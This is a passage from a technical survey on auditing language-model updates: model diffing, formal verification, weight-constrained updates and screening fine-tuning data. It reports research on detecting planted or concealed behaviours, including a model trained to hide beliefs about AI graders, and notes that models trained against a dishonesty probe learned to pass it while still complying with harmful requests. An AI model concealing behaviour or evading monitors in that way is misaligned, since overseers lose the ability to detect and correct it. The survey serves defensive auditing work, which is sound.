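The lens clearly helped, but a grade of 2 is modest. An agent earned a 2 on a model with false beliefs about baking by identifying the topic as baking advice. The agents usually didn't recover the details an inspector would want.

### Test models that are too easy to read

The lens's success may partly reflect how narrowly the test models were trained. A model trained only on documents about cake can reduce its training error by slightly favouring cake on every text. To check whether this overfitting produced the traces, the researchers replaced the part of the new model's activations along δ with the old model's. All three models they tested then predicted the fine-tuning data less well, and two of them predicted unrelated text better.

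Next they mixed ordinary web text into 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Adding 4,000 web texts weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts no agent averaged a grade above 2. In one small Llama model, however, the extra text also weakened the false beliefs, so there was less of a change to find. After broad chat training, the lens showed minimal traces or none. Fine-tuning for a broader professional field left traces that were partly detectable.

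The lens and the crosscoder are useful for different updates. The lens can identify a customer's narrow fine-tune that an ordinary crosscoder would miss, but it finds little when the update is chat training. A crosscoder found interpretable refusal features in Gemma's chat training.

How researchers train a behaviour into a model also affects how easily the behaviour can be read from the model's internals. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 test models from two small language models of about a billion weights each. Each test model was trained to treat false facts about baking as true, favour Italian food or bring up submarines in military discussions. The researchers used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried four white-box techniques on the models, including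 steering with activation differences.

Some versions of a quirk were much easier to detect than others, even though the behaviour was about equally strong. No ranking of the training methods held across all quirks, models and techniques, but quirks mixed into the ordinary data of the model's original preference training were often harder to detect than quirks added afterwards. The researchers also made 96 more models by distillation, and the quirks in these were generally far harder to detect. These results matter for real updates because developers often train on mixed data and on other models' answers.

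Test models can also have unintended faults, which *How to train your model organism* (2026) calls "collateral damage". It gives the example of two models that show the planted behaviour at similar rates but differ greatly in their ability to chat. A diff of the damaged model might reveal its poor chat ability but not the planted behaviour.

### Diff Mining

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, for how likely it is to come next. In August 2026, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, proposed comparing these scores instead of internal activations. For each token v after a text x, they calculate

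Δ^v(x) = ℓ^v_θ'(x) − ℓ^v_θ(x),

where ℓ^v is the score of v. At each position they note the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then count how often each token makes this list. The recommended settings use 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts, or 30,000 lists. If the places went to tokens at random, a given token in a vocabulary of 100,000 would appear in 0.1% of the lists. After fine-tuning on false facts about baking, "Technique" appeared in 20.1% and "Frozen" in 9.6% (one of the false facts recommended frozen butter).

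The method can pick up tokens that have become more likely but are still too unlikely to appear in the model's output. It can also separate several topics by grouping tokens whose probabilities rise together. For a model trained on false facts about baking and computer code, the method produced a group for each topic, along with a group of fragments in capitals from the headings of the training documents.

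Kocher and colleagues repeated the mixing experiment with amounts of web text ranging from none to twice the amount of fine-tuning text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the lens at every ratio, and agents that received its tokens earned higher grades, so it worked under conditions where the lens had failed. But the comparison covered only one family of test models, Qwen3 1.7B with the false baking facts. It also used a version of the lens that the lens's developers had found weaker than the Patchscope version, one that reads activations with the logit lens technique.

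They also tested a harder case, a Llama 3.3 70B model with 52 planted beliefs about what AI graders prefer, which its developers had trained it to conceal. In a single pass over web text, they found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, such as "chocolate" for the belief that graders like recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit the dish. Spanish and multilingual texts produced colour words, which matched another belief, and school maths problems produced "odds", which matched one more. An inspector who used only English web text would have missed both of these beliefs.

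The researchers matched tokens to a list of beliefs they already had. An auditor without that list who sees "chocolate", "math" and "population" has useful clues but still has to work out what the model does with those words. Diff Mining can also pick up side effects of fine-tuning. Adding web text to the fine-tuning data often raised the scores of pornographic words, perhaps because the extra text undid some of the earlier suppression of such language.

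### Comparing answers with a language model

Most users of hosted models can't get activations or complete token scores, but they can collect answers from both versions and have a language model describe the differences. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested this on 1,000 real user prompts in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (February 2026). A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, software grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables".

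They compared this with a method that runs both sets of answers through a separate reader model and its sparse autoencoder, then picks the features whose frequency differs most between the sets. They checked the hypotheses by having a language model judge answers to 500 new prompts. It recorded how often the described behaviour appeared and, when it did, how often the hypothesis was right about which model showed it.

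Both methods found that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. This behaviour identified the right model every time it appeared, but it appeared in only 17 of 500 new cases (3.4%). The language-model method also found that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496. Overall, the methods were about equally accurate. The autoencoder tended to identify specific symbols and phrases, while the language model described behaviour more generally.

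Neither method found the planted behaviour in a Gemma model trained to assume, without mentioning it, that its user was a woman. They instead found that the model's answers were shorter and less detailed and sometimes broke off or repeated themselves. The language-model method also found more factual errors. These differences were real side effects of the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues later found that few of the 1,000 prompts gave the model a reason to reveal its assumption and that it never stated the assumption in its answers, so no method that reads only those answers could have found it. The researchers think access to the model's internals might have helped, but they didn't test this.

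The same study compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable version and a preview from September 2025. Neither method needed Google's help, and both pointed to differences that Google hadn't documented. The stable version was more conversational and used more narrative, while the preview used more headings, tables and mathematical notation. A direct count confirmed two of these differences: tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and typeset equations in 5.2% and 11.1%. These are hardly safety problems, but they could break a company's software that processes the answers.

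### What a diff can establish

Every method here requires the old version of the model, or at least its recorded outputs on the same texts. An operator who deletes the old version after an update loses most of these options. The methods differ considerably in what else an inspector needs.

| Method | Access needed | Main cost in the studies |
|---|---|---|
| Stage-wise retraining | Activations of two checkpoints of one model, an autoencoder for the old one, the fine-tuning data | Four further training runs of the autoencoder |
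| Crosscoder | Activations of both models on matching texts | Training on roughly 100 to 200 million tokens |
| Activation Difference Lens | Activations of both checkpoints, and the ability to alter them for steering | Five tokens from each of 10,000 texts, plus the agent's work |
| Diff Mining | Token scores from both models, which must share a vocabulary | 30 tokens from each of 1,000 texts |
| Comparing answers | Text only | 1,000 answers from each model, plus a language model to compare them |

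The last two methods are a sensible starting point for a routine update because they require few resources and their results are easy to check. Kocher and colleagues recommend Diff Mining as one of the first steps in any audit. A crosscoder is more appropriate for a major release, where a developer can justify the compute needed to train it and the time needed to read its features.

A diff can show that something changed if someone confirms the finding independently, as counting tables did for Gemini and steering did for the sleeper agents. But the change it reports may not be the most important one. The Gemma model's brief, faulty answers, for example, were easier to find than its assumption about the user.

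The value of a clean diff depends on how often the method detects harmful changes. Suppose one update in five introduces a harmful change and the method never raises a false alarm. The lens identified the broad purpose of narrow fine-tuning 91% of the time. If it caught harmful changes at that rate, a clean result would lower the probability of a harmful change from 20% to about 2%. If it caught only 10% of them, the probability would still be about 18%. The lens found little after chat training, so the detection rate for a commercial update trained on varied data could be much closer to 10% than to 91%. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation can't show which differences a method has missed, and they don't consider the methods they tested ready to serve as a safety audit on their own.

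## Reusing mathematical proofs when a network is updated

Comparing two models on sample texts can miss a change that appears only on other texts. Formal verification avoids this by proving a statement about every input in a region. So far, it has been applied mostly to small networks that recognise images, classify particles or help aircraft avoid collisions. Some researchers have found ways to reuse a proof when the weights change.

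### What a proof covers

A verification problem consists of a network, a region of inputs and a limit on the output. The region might contain every image made by lightening or darkening each pixel of a handwritten 7 by up to a fixed amount, and the limit might be that "7" keeps the highest score. There are infinitely many such images, so testing can't settle whether the limit holds. A verifier can settle it by proving that the limit holds throughout the region or by finding a counterexample. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) call a verifier complete if it always reaches one of these results, given enough time.

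The property in this example is local robustness, which concerns inputs close to one chosen input. Global robustness requires any two similar inputs to get the same answer. For collision-avoidance networks, researchers also prove limits that hold over whole ranges of sensor readings.

### Bounding and splitting

The simplest way to prove a limit is to pass intervals through the network instead of single numbers. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use a small network that makes a convenient example. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and its output is

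y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose someone wants to prove that y never exceeds 2.6. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU leaves it unchanged. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so after ReLU it lies between 0 and 1. Adding the two intervals shows only that y lies between 0 and 3, which doesn't prove the limit of 2.6.

The true maximum of y is 2. The interval method overestimates it because it adds the largest value of each term, although the first term reaches its largest value only at x₂ = 1 and the second only at x₂ = 0. Branch-and-bound reduces this error by splitting the region and bounding each part separately. Here, halving the range of x₂ is enough.

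| Part of the region | Largest x₁ + x₂ | Largest x₁ − x₂ | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ from 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| x₂ from 0.5 to 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Both bounds are below 2.6, so the proof is complete. Halving the range of x₁ would not have helped, because the bound for x₁ between 0.5 and 1 would still have been 3. Much of a verifier's work is finding splits that help.

Splitting input ranges is too slow for images with thousands of pixels, so verifiers for image networks usually split on a neuron instead. They treat the case where the input to a ReLU is negative separately from the case where it isn't. In the example, y is x₁ + x₂ if x₁ − x₂ is negative and 2x₁ otherwise, so this split gives the exact maximum of 2. But a network with n ReLUs can require up to 2ⁿ cases, so verifiers use rules of thumb to pick the most useful splits first. Modern tools also replace plain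 intervals with shapes that track how neurons depend on one another, which tightens the bounds and reduces the number of splits.

### What an update does to a proof

Every number in such a proof comes from the weights. Suppose an update multiplies the second term of the example by 1.15:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 1.15 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The bound for the first half of the region rises to 1.5 + 1.15 = 2.65, which is above the limit of 2.6, so the proof fails. The limit still holds, since the new maximum is 2.15, but the old proof no longer shows it. As with a frozen probe that stops working, the failure alone doesn't show that the model has become worse.

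Even if the weights stay the same, a proof can depend on how a computer rounds numbers when a value is very close to a limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers of the field's annual contest check counterexamples by running the network on one fixed version of the software.

### Bounding the gap between two networks

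Instead of proving the property again, a verifier can prove that the new network's output stays close to the old one's. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, call this differential verification. The aim is to show that

|f'(x) − f(x)| < ε

for every input x in a region, where f is the old network, f' the new one and ε a small tolerance.

A network with a single neuron shows why this requires its own method. The neuron multiplies an input x between 0 and 1 by a weight, and an update raises that weight from 1.00 to 1.02. If a verifier bounds each network alone, the old output lies between 0 and 1 and the new one between 0 and 1.02. It then has to allow for the old output being 1 while the new one is 0, and for the old output being 0 while the new one is 1.02. So it can only conclude that the gap lies between −1 and 1.02. But both networks receive the same x, so the gap is

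1.02x − 1.00x = 0.02x,

which lies between 0 and 0.02. Tracking the difference directly makes the interval about a hundred times narrower.

In a larger network, the verifier tracks the difference layer by layer. Suppose a connection has the old weight w and the new weight w', and the activation entering it has changed from h to h + δ. The gap it passes on is

w'(h + δ) − wh = w'δ + (w' − w)h.

The first term carries forward the gap from earlier layers, and the second adds the gap that this weight creates. The verifier sums these terms over all connections into a neuron, then applies ReLU. If the neuron is active in both networks throughout the region, the gap stays the same, and if it is inactive in both, the gap becomes zero. If the neuron can switch on or off within the region in either network, the verifier usually has to approximate the gap.

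Paulsen and colleagues showed that ordinary verifiers handle this problem badly. They gave the verifiers two identical networks and asked for a proof that the outputs were the same. One tool timed out after several hours, and another couldn't have found the proof however long it ran. Their own tool, ReluDiff, proved it in less than a second. It also proved 745 of 842 properties of networks that avoid collisions, read handwritten digits or recognise human activities, while no other tool proved more than 413.

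A bound on the gap between the old and new outputs can also extend an older finding to the updated network. If someone has proved that the old output never exceeds 2.5 and that an update raises it by at most 0.05, the new output can't exceed 2.55. This also works for properties that are hard to write as formulas, provided that a small enough change in the output couldn't affect them. In effect, the inspected network serves as the specification for the updated one. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that equivalence properties like this bound are comparatively easy to formalise, while specifying what a network ought to do is at most a partly solved problem.

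### Later tools, and a limit they share

*NeuroDiff* (2020), from the same group as ReluDiff, approximated the gap more finely. *DiffRNN* (2020) extended the method to recurrent networks, which process sequences one step at a time. Their activation functions are harder to handle because the verifier must bound a difference that depends on two variables.

Teuber and colleagues built a further successor, VeryDiff, and tested it on networks that had been pruned (had some of their weights removed) and, in some cases, then trained further. VeryDiff proved 457 of the digit properties and 169 of the collision-avoidance properties, while NeuroDiff proved 410 and 121. On problems that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically 4.5 times as fast for digits and 43 times for collision avoidance. The researchers caution that this advantage may shrink as the difference in weights grows.

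They also found that differential verification doesn't help prove that two classifiers always choose the same class. Two networks can give nearly identical scores and still choose different classes. If the old scores for two classes are 0.51 and 0.49, a shift of 0.02 in each can reverse their order. The same problem arises each time a language model chooses a word, and one different word can change the rest of the answer.

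Pruning changes some of a classifier's answers, so the old and new networks usually don't agree everywhere in a large input region. Teuber and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker property, that the new network must choose the same class wherever the old one is confident, for example at least 90% sure. On networks that classify particles for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, VeryDiff proved 77 such properties, while α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier, proved 18. The guarantee depends on trusting the old network's confidence, which is reasonable if somebody has checked it, and it doesn't cover inputs where the old network was unsure.

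General verifiers may catch up on such comparisons. Ladner and colleagues report that the standard format for stating verification problems gained support in 2026 for properties that involve several networks.

### Starting from the old proof

Ugare and colleagues keep the original property and try to reuse work from its proof. A branch-and-bound proof produces a tree. Its root is the whole problem, each fork is a split, and each leaf is a part that the verifier proved. Their tool, IVAN, saves this tree and begins the proof for the updated network at the leaves.

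In the two-input example, the old tree has two leaves, one for each half of the range of x₂. After the update to 1.15, the verifier can start from these halves instead of retrying the whole region. The half with x₂ above 0.5 still passes, with a bound of 2 + 0.575 = 2.575. The other half fails at 2.65, so the verifier splits it at x₂ = 0.25. The new bounds are 2.40 and about 2.36, which completes the proof.

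IVAN also improves the tree before reusing it. It measures how much each split tightened the bounds in the old proof and removes the splits that helped little. When it needs new splits, it favours the ones that worked well before. In the researchers' small example, a proof from scratch took nine bound calculations, reusing the original tree took five and reusing the pruned tree took three.

The tests of IVAN used image classifiers whose weights had been rounded to 16 or 8 bits. The average speedup over a fresh proof (a geometric mean) was 2.4 times. Depending on the network, it ranged from 1.9 to 4.4 times at 16 bits and from 1.3 to 2.0 times at 8 bits. In the best case, pruning cut a tree of 345 nodes to 28, and the proof took 1.73 seconds instead of 75.54, about 43 times as fast. Easy problems became slightly slower, but they took little time either way.

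The old and new networks must have the same architecture, since the tree refers to particular neurons. The weights must also be similar for reuse to save time. When the researchers added random noise of up to 2% to every weight, IVAN was still faster than proving from scratch on all five image networks. At 10% it was slower on four of them. A bad starting tree slows IVAN down but can't produce a false proof, because IVAN checks every leaf against the new weights.

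Ugare and colleagues can guarantee that the old tree will work without further splits only if the update is confined to the last layer. The size of the update, measured as a norm, must then be at most

m / (‖c‖ · η),

where m is the margin by which the old proof succeeded, c is the vector that defines the property, and η is the greatest possible length of the activations entering the last layer. With a margin of 0.5, a c of length 1 and activations no longer than 10, the update can have a norm of up to 0.05.

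Rounding and random noise are the updates least likely to damage a finding, as the tests of frozen probes after quantisation showed. Ugare and colleagues mention fine-tuning as a use for IVAN but didn't test it. They argue that even 2% noise on every weight changes a network more than fine-tuning usually does. That may be true of the size of the change, but fine-tuning moves weights in a chosen direction, and we don't yet know how well old splits work after that kind of change.

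### One proof for a range of weights

A network that learns while in use may need a new proof every few seconds. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, studied one such network, which predicts human movements. They wanted to confirm after each update that the predicted speeds and accelerations stayed within reasonable limits.

They first reused the old branches, much as IVAN does later. They then replaced each weight with an interval, which produces an "interval network" that stands for every ordinary network whose weights lie inside those intervals. Any limit proved for the interval network holds for all of them. In the two-input example, the weight on the second term could be anything from 0.95 to 1.05. The bounds for the two halves would be 2.55 and 2.525, both below 2.6, so no update within that range would need a new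 proof. An update to 1.15 would fall outside it, and the verifier would have to build a new interval network around the current weights. (An operator could instead refuse any update that leaves the proved range.)

| Method | Motion prediction, seconds per update | Image classification, seconds per update |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh proof each time | 11.55 | 74.77 |
| Reusing branches | 3.90 | 24.26 |
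| Reusing branches, with an interval network | 0.43 | 7.79 |

The motion network had four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. Wei and Liu set the width of the intervals to five times the largest change in a single update. Wider intervals cover more updates but loosen the bounds, so the verifier proves less. At this setting, the share of the input region that the verifier could prove safe fell only from 93.7% to 93.1%. Even the fresh proofs left about 6% of the region unproved, so a robot would need some other safeguard for those inputs.

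Proofs can also be reused between inputs. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022) observed in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* that, after a few layers, one input region can end up inside another. If the verifier has already proved the larger region safe from that layer onwards, it can stop checking the smaller one there. Up to 95% of new problems matched an earlier proof in this way. The method assumes an unchanged network, but a proof about the later layers would still hold after an update that altered only the earlier ones.

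### How large a network verifiers can handle

The networks in these studies are tiny compared with language models. Those in the IVAN study had 300 to 9,508 neurons. Athavale and colleagues say that local robustness tools can handle networks with thousands of neurons. For global robustness, the previous limit was about 15 neurons. Their new tool, which adapts VeryDiff's method to compare two inputs on one network, handled networks up to 500 neurons wide, or with six layers of 50 neurons.

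The annual competition includes some larger networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won both that year and in 2026. In both years, teams entered tools for VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million weights, and the 2026 benchmarks also included a vision transformer. Entering a tool for a network doesn't show how much the tool proved about it. Network size is also only a rough measure of difficulty, because a large network becomes easier to verify if the input region is so small that few neurons can switch on or off. For larger networks, one of the 2025 tools had a separate method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

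The feedforward blocks of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, contain 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 neurons, 48 times as many as IVAN's largest network. The model computes all of them again for every token, so a text of a thousand tokens involves about 459 million neuron values. α,β-CROWN supports transformers, but scale remains a barrier because the bounds loosen at every layer and the number of possible splits grows rapidly.

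An interval network of this width would run into difficulty after a single layer. In the 4096 × 4096 matrix used earlier, each output is typically about 1.28 for inputs of typical size 1. If each weight may move by 0.001, or 5%, an output could shift by up to about 4096 × 0.001 = 4.1, more than three times its typical size. Real updates rarely push every weight in the worst direction at once, but a proof has to cover that case.

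### What would a proof about honesty say?

The second problem, which faster verifiers wouldn't solve, is that someone has to write the property down. This is easy for an image classifier. The region is a set of small changes to pixels, and the limit is that one score stays above the others. Verifiers usually work with conditions of this kind, which compare weighted sums of the outputs with fixed numbers.

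Honesty has no such formula. Whether an answer is honest depends on what the model represents as true as well as its words, so the same false sentence can be a lie from one model and a mistake from another. The input region is also hard to define. "Every request for help with malware" isn't a range of numbers, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of twenty tokens. A verifier could cover small changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model, but most points in that region correspond to no text, and a paraphrase of the same request may lie far outside it.

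An inspector could use a probe in place of the missing formula. A verifier can take as input the condition that a dishonesty probe's score w·h stays below a threshold. But the proof would cover only the probe's score, and models trained against a frozen probe have learned to pass it while still complying with harmful requests.

An equivalence proof shows that a new model behaves like an inspected one. The new model therefore keeps any good qualities the inspected one had, and nobody has to define honesty. These proofs suit compression best, because it isn't meant to change behaviour. Fine-tuning does aim to change behaviour, so someone would again have to write a description, this time of the inputs on which the model should behave as before.

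### Narrow properties and small components

Neither obstacle rules out proofs about parts of a system. Verifiers can handle some networks that have practical uses. Athavale and colleagues tested classifiers of the kind that run on chips at CERN and on wearable devices. An operator who updates such a network can already use the methods described here.

A proof can also cover a single layer of a language model, but the result may not be very useful. For the rank-1 update worked through earlier, the proof shows that the output can move by at most 0.8 × 64 = 51.2, which is more than 60% of its usual length. A shift that large could still change the model's behaviour completely.

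The safety filters around a language model are more promising, because some of them are probes. The proof for a linear probe takes one line. If an update moves an activation by at most ρ, the score moves by at most ‖w‖ρ. If w has length 1, a request that scored 1.5 above the threshold will still trigger the probe as long as its activation has moved by less than 1.5. This holds for every update, including fine-tuning, but it doesn't establish how far an update moves the activations. Proving a useful limit on that distance for the whole language model is again difficult because of the model's size, so in practice an operator would have to measure the movement on sample texts.

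## Checking or restricting an update before it is released

Wei and Liu's interval networks show that a proof can hold for a range of weights. If a developer keeps the weights within that range during training, they don't have to inspect the model again for the property that the proof covers. So far, researchers have done this only for small networks and for the last layers of larger ones. For whole language models, developers have to rely on weaker checks of the training data, the training run and the finished model.

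### A region where every model passes

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call such a range a locally invariant domain. Let θ be the current weights, φ a loss that measures how badly the model does on one example, and δ the highest acceptable average loss. A connected region T of possible weights that contains θ is a locally invariant domain if

E[φ(θ', x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ' in T,

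where E is the average over the task's inputs x and correct answers y. If φ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, δ = 0.05 means that every model in the region answers at least 95% of inputs correctly. The condition doesn't mention the new training data or the training method. It therefore holds even if somebody chose the data to do damage, as long as the new weights stay in T.

A region that contains only θ satisfies the definition but allows no updates, so the aim is to find a large one. A linear classifier shows what limits its size. Suppose it computes a score w·x and answers "yes" if the score is positive. One input scores 0.5, and the absolute values of its entries add up to 10. If an update u moves no weight by more than ε, the score changes by at most

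|u·x| ≤ ε(|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|) = 10ε.

For any ε below 0.05 this is less than the margin of 0.5, so no such update can reverse the decision.

The region doesn't have to give every weight the same room. If the input is (4, 3, 2, 1), the weights may move by up to r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄ as long as

4r₁ + 3r₂ + 2r₃ + r₄ < 0.5.

Freezing the first three weights lets the fourth move by almost 0.5, ten times as far as before. Whether this helps depends on which weights the next task needs. Each additional input adds another condition of this kind, and inputs with narrow margins restrict the region most. A limit on the average loss is somewhat less restrictive, because with δ = 0.05 the developer can ignore the five tightest of a hundred conditions.

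The allowed change in each weight shrinks quickly in larger models. For a layer with 4,096 inputs of typical size 1, a margin of 0.5 allows each weight to move by only 0.5/4096, or about 0.00012, which is 0.6% of a typical weight of 0.02.

### Searching for a large region

Nobody can feasibly compute the largest region of arbitrary shape, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mostly use boxes, which set a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Interval bounds then give the worst loss that any weights in the box could produce on each example. The search tries to maximise

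size of T + λ(δ − worst-case average loss)

by alternating between two steps. One adjusts the box, and the other raises the penalty λ when the worst-case loss is above δ or lowers it when there is slack. The search can overshoot, so a separate calculation checks the final box.

In one test, smaller boxes from early in the search left the network better able to learn a second task than the larger ones found later. The search apparently kept widening the ranges allowed for weights that hardly affected the output, while the weights that mattered stayed almost fixed. The researchers therefore save several boxes during the search and choose among them when the next round of training starts.

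During training, a projection step moves any weight outside the box back to the nearest limit. If the limits are 0.95 and 1.05 and a training update would set the weight to 1.12, the projection sets it to 1.05. When a model has learned several tasks, its weights must stay in the overlap of the tasks' boxes. If a second task's limits are 0.99 and 1.10, the weight must stay between 0.99 and 1.05.

The definition concerns all possible inputs, but a developer can test only a sample. For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a safety allowance of

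√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

for N examples and a probability β that the guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 examples and β = 5%, the allowance is 0.039. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, the worst-case rate on the sample therefore has to be 6.1% or lower. With 10,000 examples, 8.8% is enough. The examples should play no part in choosing the box, or this allowance is too small.

They must also be random draws from the inputs that the guarantee is meant to cover, so a set of deliberately hard cases doesn't qualify. This limits the guarantee's use for safety, because attackers don't choose their prompts at random. The guarantee also covers only average performance, so an updated model can meet it and still fail completely on one uncommon category of request.

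### How much the networks could still learn

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced the main predecessor of this method, InterContiNet, for networks that learn one task after another. After each task, InterContiNet fits a box around the weights, and the next task's box has to lie inside it. The developer chooses what share of the current accuracy to protect. In one test, a network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. Protecting 95% of that guaranteed about 90.5% accuracy on that task's training examples, whatever the network learned later.

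Guaranteeing a higher accuracy leaves a smaller box and less room to learn new tasks. But actual accuracy can be far above the guarantee. When the researchers protected only 5% of the accuracy, the network still stayed above 90% accuracy on the first task throughout the experiment.

Keeping weights within a shrinking range makes learning hard. On handwritten digits introduced two at a time, InterContiNet ended with 40.7% accuracy across all ten, compared with 19.0% for ordinary sequential training and 98.5% for a network trained on all the digits together. On small colour photographs it reached 19.1%, compared with 82.7% for training on all the classes together. Wołczyk and colleagues also had to avoid batch normalisation, a common component whose running averages can't be bounded in advance.

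Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that their boxes were less prone to collapse. Their digit network had two convolutional layers of eight channels each and one dense layer. Training it on two tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to find the box, compared with 70 for InterContiNet and 16 for ordinary training. With a standard box, the network reached only 20% accuracy on a second task. When the search could use some data from that task to choose which 82.5% of the weights to freeze, accuracy rose to 73%, though it varied a lot between runs.

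For photographs, the researchers trained a standard network called ResNet18 on the first task and then updated only its final part. For text, they kept the language models frozen and trained a single linear layer to recognise hate speech or sentiment from embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. The updated classifiers kept useful guaranteed accuracy on the original task, and sometimes did no worse on the new task than classifiers updated by a conventional method. No experiment tested the restriction on updates to a language model's own weights. Interval bounds loosen with depth, and the researchers expect the early layers of a deep network to end up practically frozen.

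Even a perfect method would protect only the property somebody had written down. The hate-speech guarantee covers average accuracy on one collection of comments. A guarantee about refusals would not have stopped the emergent misalignment that Rao and colleagues studied, because that misalignment hardly affected their models' answers to harmful requests.

### In-cell learning

Other researchers protect the released file instead of the model's behaviour. Rounding to 4 bits gives all weights within a small range the same stored value. With steps of 0.01, a weight stored as 0.02 can move by almost 0.005 in either direction and still round to the same 4-bit code.

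Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, write new facts into these gaps. For each weight w they work out its room M, the distance to the nearer edge of its gap minus a small safety margin. They then train two thin tables A and B, as in LoRA, and use the weight

w' = w + M · tanh(k(BA)),

where k is a constant and BA stands for the entry that belongs to this weight. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so training can't push a weight out of its gap. The update is a separate file, and deleting it restores the release exactly.

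After being updated, published 4-bit versions of Qwen3 and Gemma models recalled 83% to 99% of a set of real facts. The researchers had checked that six of the original models couldn't recall these facts, but hadn't checked the three largest, which had up to 27 billion weights.

The drawbacks are easiest to see in a test with 1,000 invented facts and a model of 1.7 billion weights. Lower perplexity on LAMBADA, a set of texts unrelated to the training data, means the model lost less of its general ability.

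| Update | Facts recalled | Perplexity | Released file recoverable from the new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.7 | – |
| In-cell, rank 16 | 44.4% | 33.4 | Yes |
| In-cell, rank 64 | 66.7% | 42.3 | Yes |
| All weights trained, inside the gaps | 58.9% | 71.0 | Yes |
| All weights trained, no limits | 59.3% | 74.8 | No |

The last two rows used more general text during training than the others, so they are best compared with each other. Keeping the weights inside the gaps barely reduced recall, but it didn't prevent a large loss of general ability. In another run, Liu's team took an update that had already failed and moved every weight back into its gap. All the stored codes were then intact, but perplexity was about two million.

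With Liu and colleagues' method, the inspected file stays recoverable bit for bit, so anyone can compare the updated model with it or go back to it. They don't claim that tests of the released model remain valid for the updated one, which computes a different function. Rounding errors the same size as an in-cell update did little harm to Duan's probes, but that result is limited evidence about in-cell updates, because training determines their direction.

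Each update also leaves less room for the next. In sequences of updates to the 1.7-billion-weight model, each update typically left 78% to 85% of the room that the previous one had left. The operator can create new room by rounding the updated weights to a new 4-bit file, but this lowered average test accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points each time. The new file is also a new release, so it needs its own inspection.

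### Screening the training data

A provider that can't restrict the weights this tightly can still look for trouble in a customer's training data. One method uses the persona directions described earlier. Let v be a direction for harmful behaviour, and let a(x, y) be the model's average activation when it reads answer y to prompt x. The provider scores each training example by

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y')],

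where y' is the answer the model would have given itself. If the training answer scores 3.0 along v and the model's own answer 2.9, the example has little to teach. If the model's own answer scores −1.0, training on the example would push the model towards the harmful persona.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested such scores in *Concept Influence* on data sets in which half the examples were harmful. They removed the highest-scoring examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the rest, and found that the model behaved much less maliciously. Their most accurate method, which also estimates how each example would change the weights, took 1,170 seconds per 1,000 examples. The formula above took 142 seconds, and a version that leaves out the model's own answer took 57. These two faster methods were often about as good as older ones that took roughly 1,200 seconds.

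Screening is harder when the data looks harmless. *DataShield* (2026) ranks such data by a direction for compliance instead of one for a harmful persona. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples it ranked riskiest made attacks on the model much more successful, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 it ranked safest preserved the model's safety. Guo and colleagues had found that examples did similar damage however strongly their gradients conflicted with safety, so the choice of score seems to matter. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found that scores estimating each example's influence work best for filtering data for the model that produced them, so a provider should recompute the scores for each base model it offers.

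Asking a strong language model to read the fine-tuning data and predict its effect doesn't work well yet. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assembled more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on given data would increase a particular fault, such as deception. On a balanced test set, where guessing would score about 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. A system that combined an AI's reading of the data with past failure rates and the model's behaviour before training reached 69.7%.

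This is useful for deciding where to look first, but not for approving updates. Suppose the system is right 70% of the time, both when a fault appears and when it doesn't. Faults appeared in about 22% of Chen's test cases, and at that rate six in ten warnings would be false alarms. Removing flagged examples from a real data set usually improved models' answers to multiple-choice questions, but showed little advantage in open-ended conversations.

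### Steering during training

A provider can also change the training itself. Preventive steering adds a harmful persona direction e to the activations while the model trains:

h' = h + αe,

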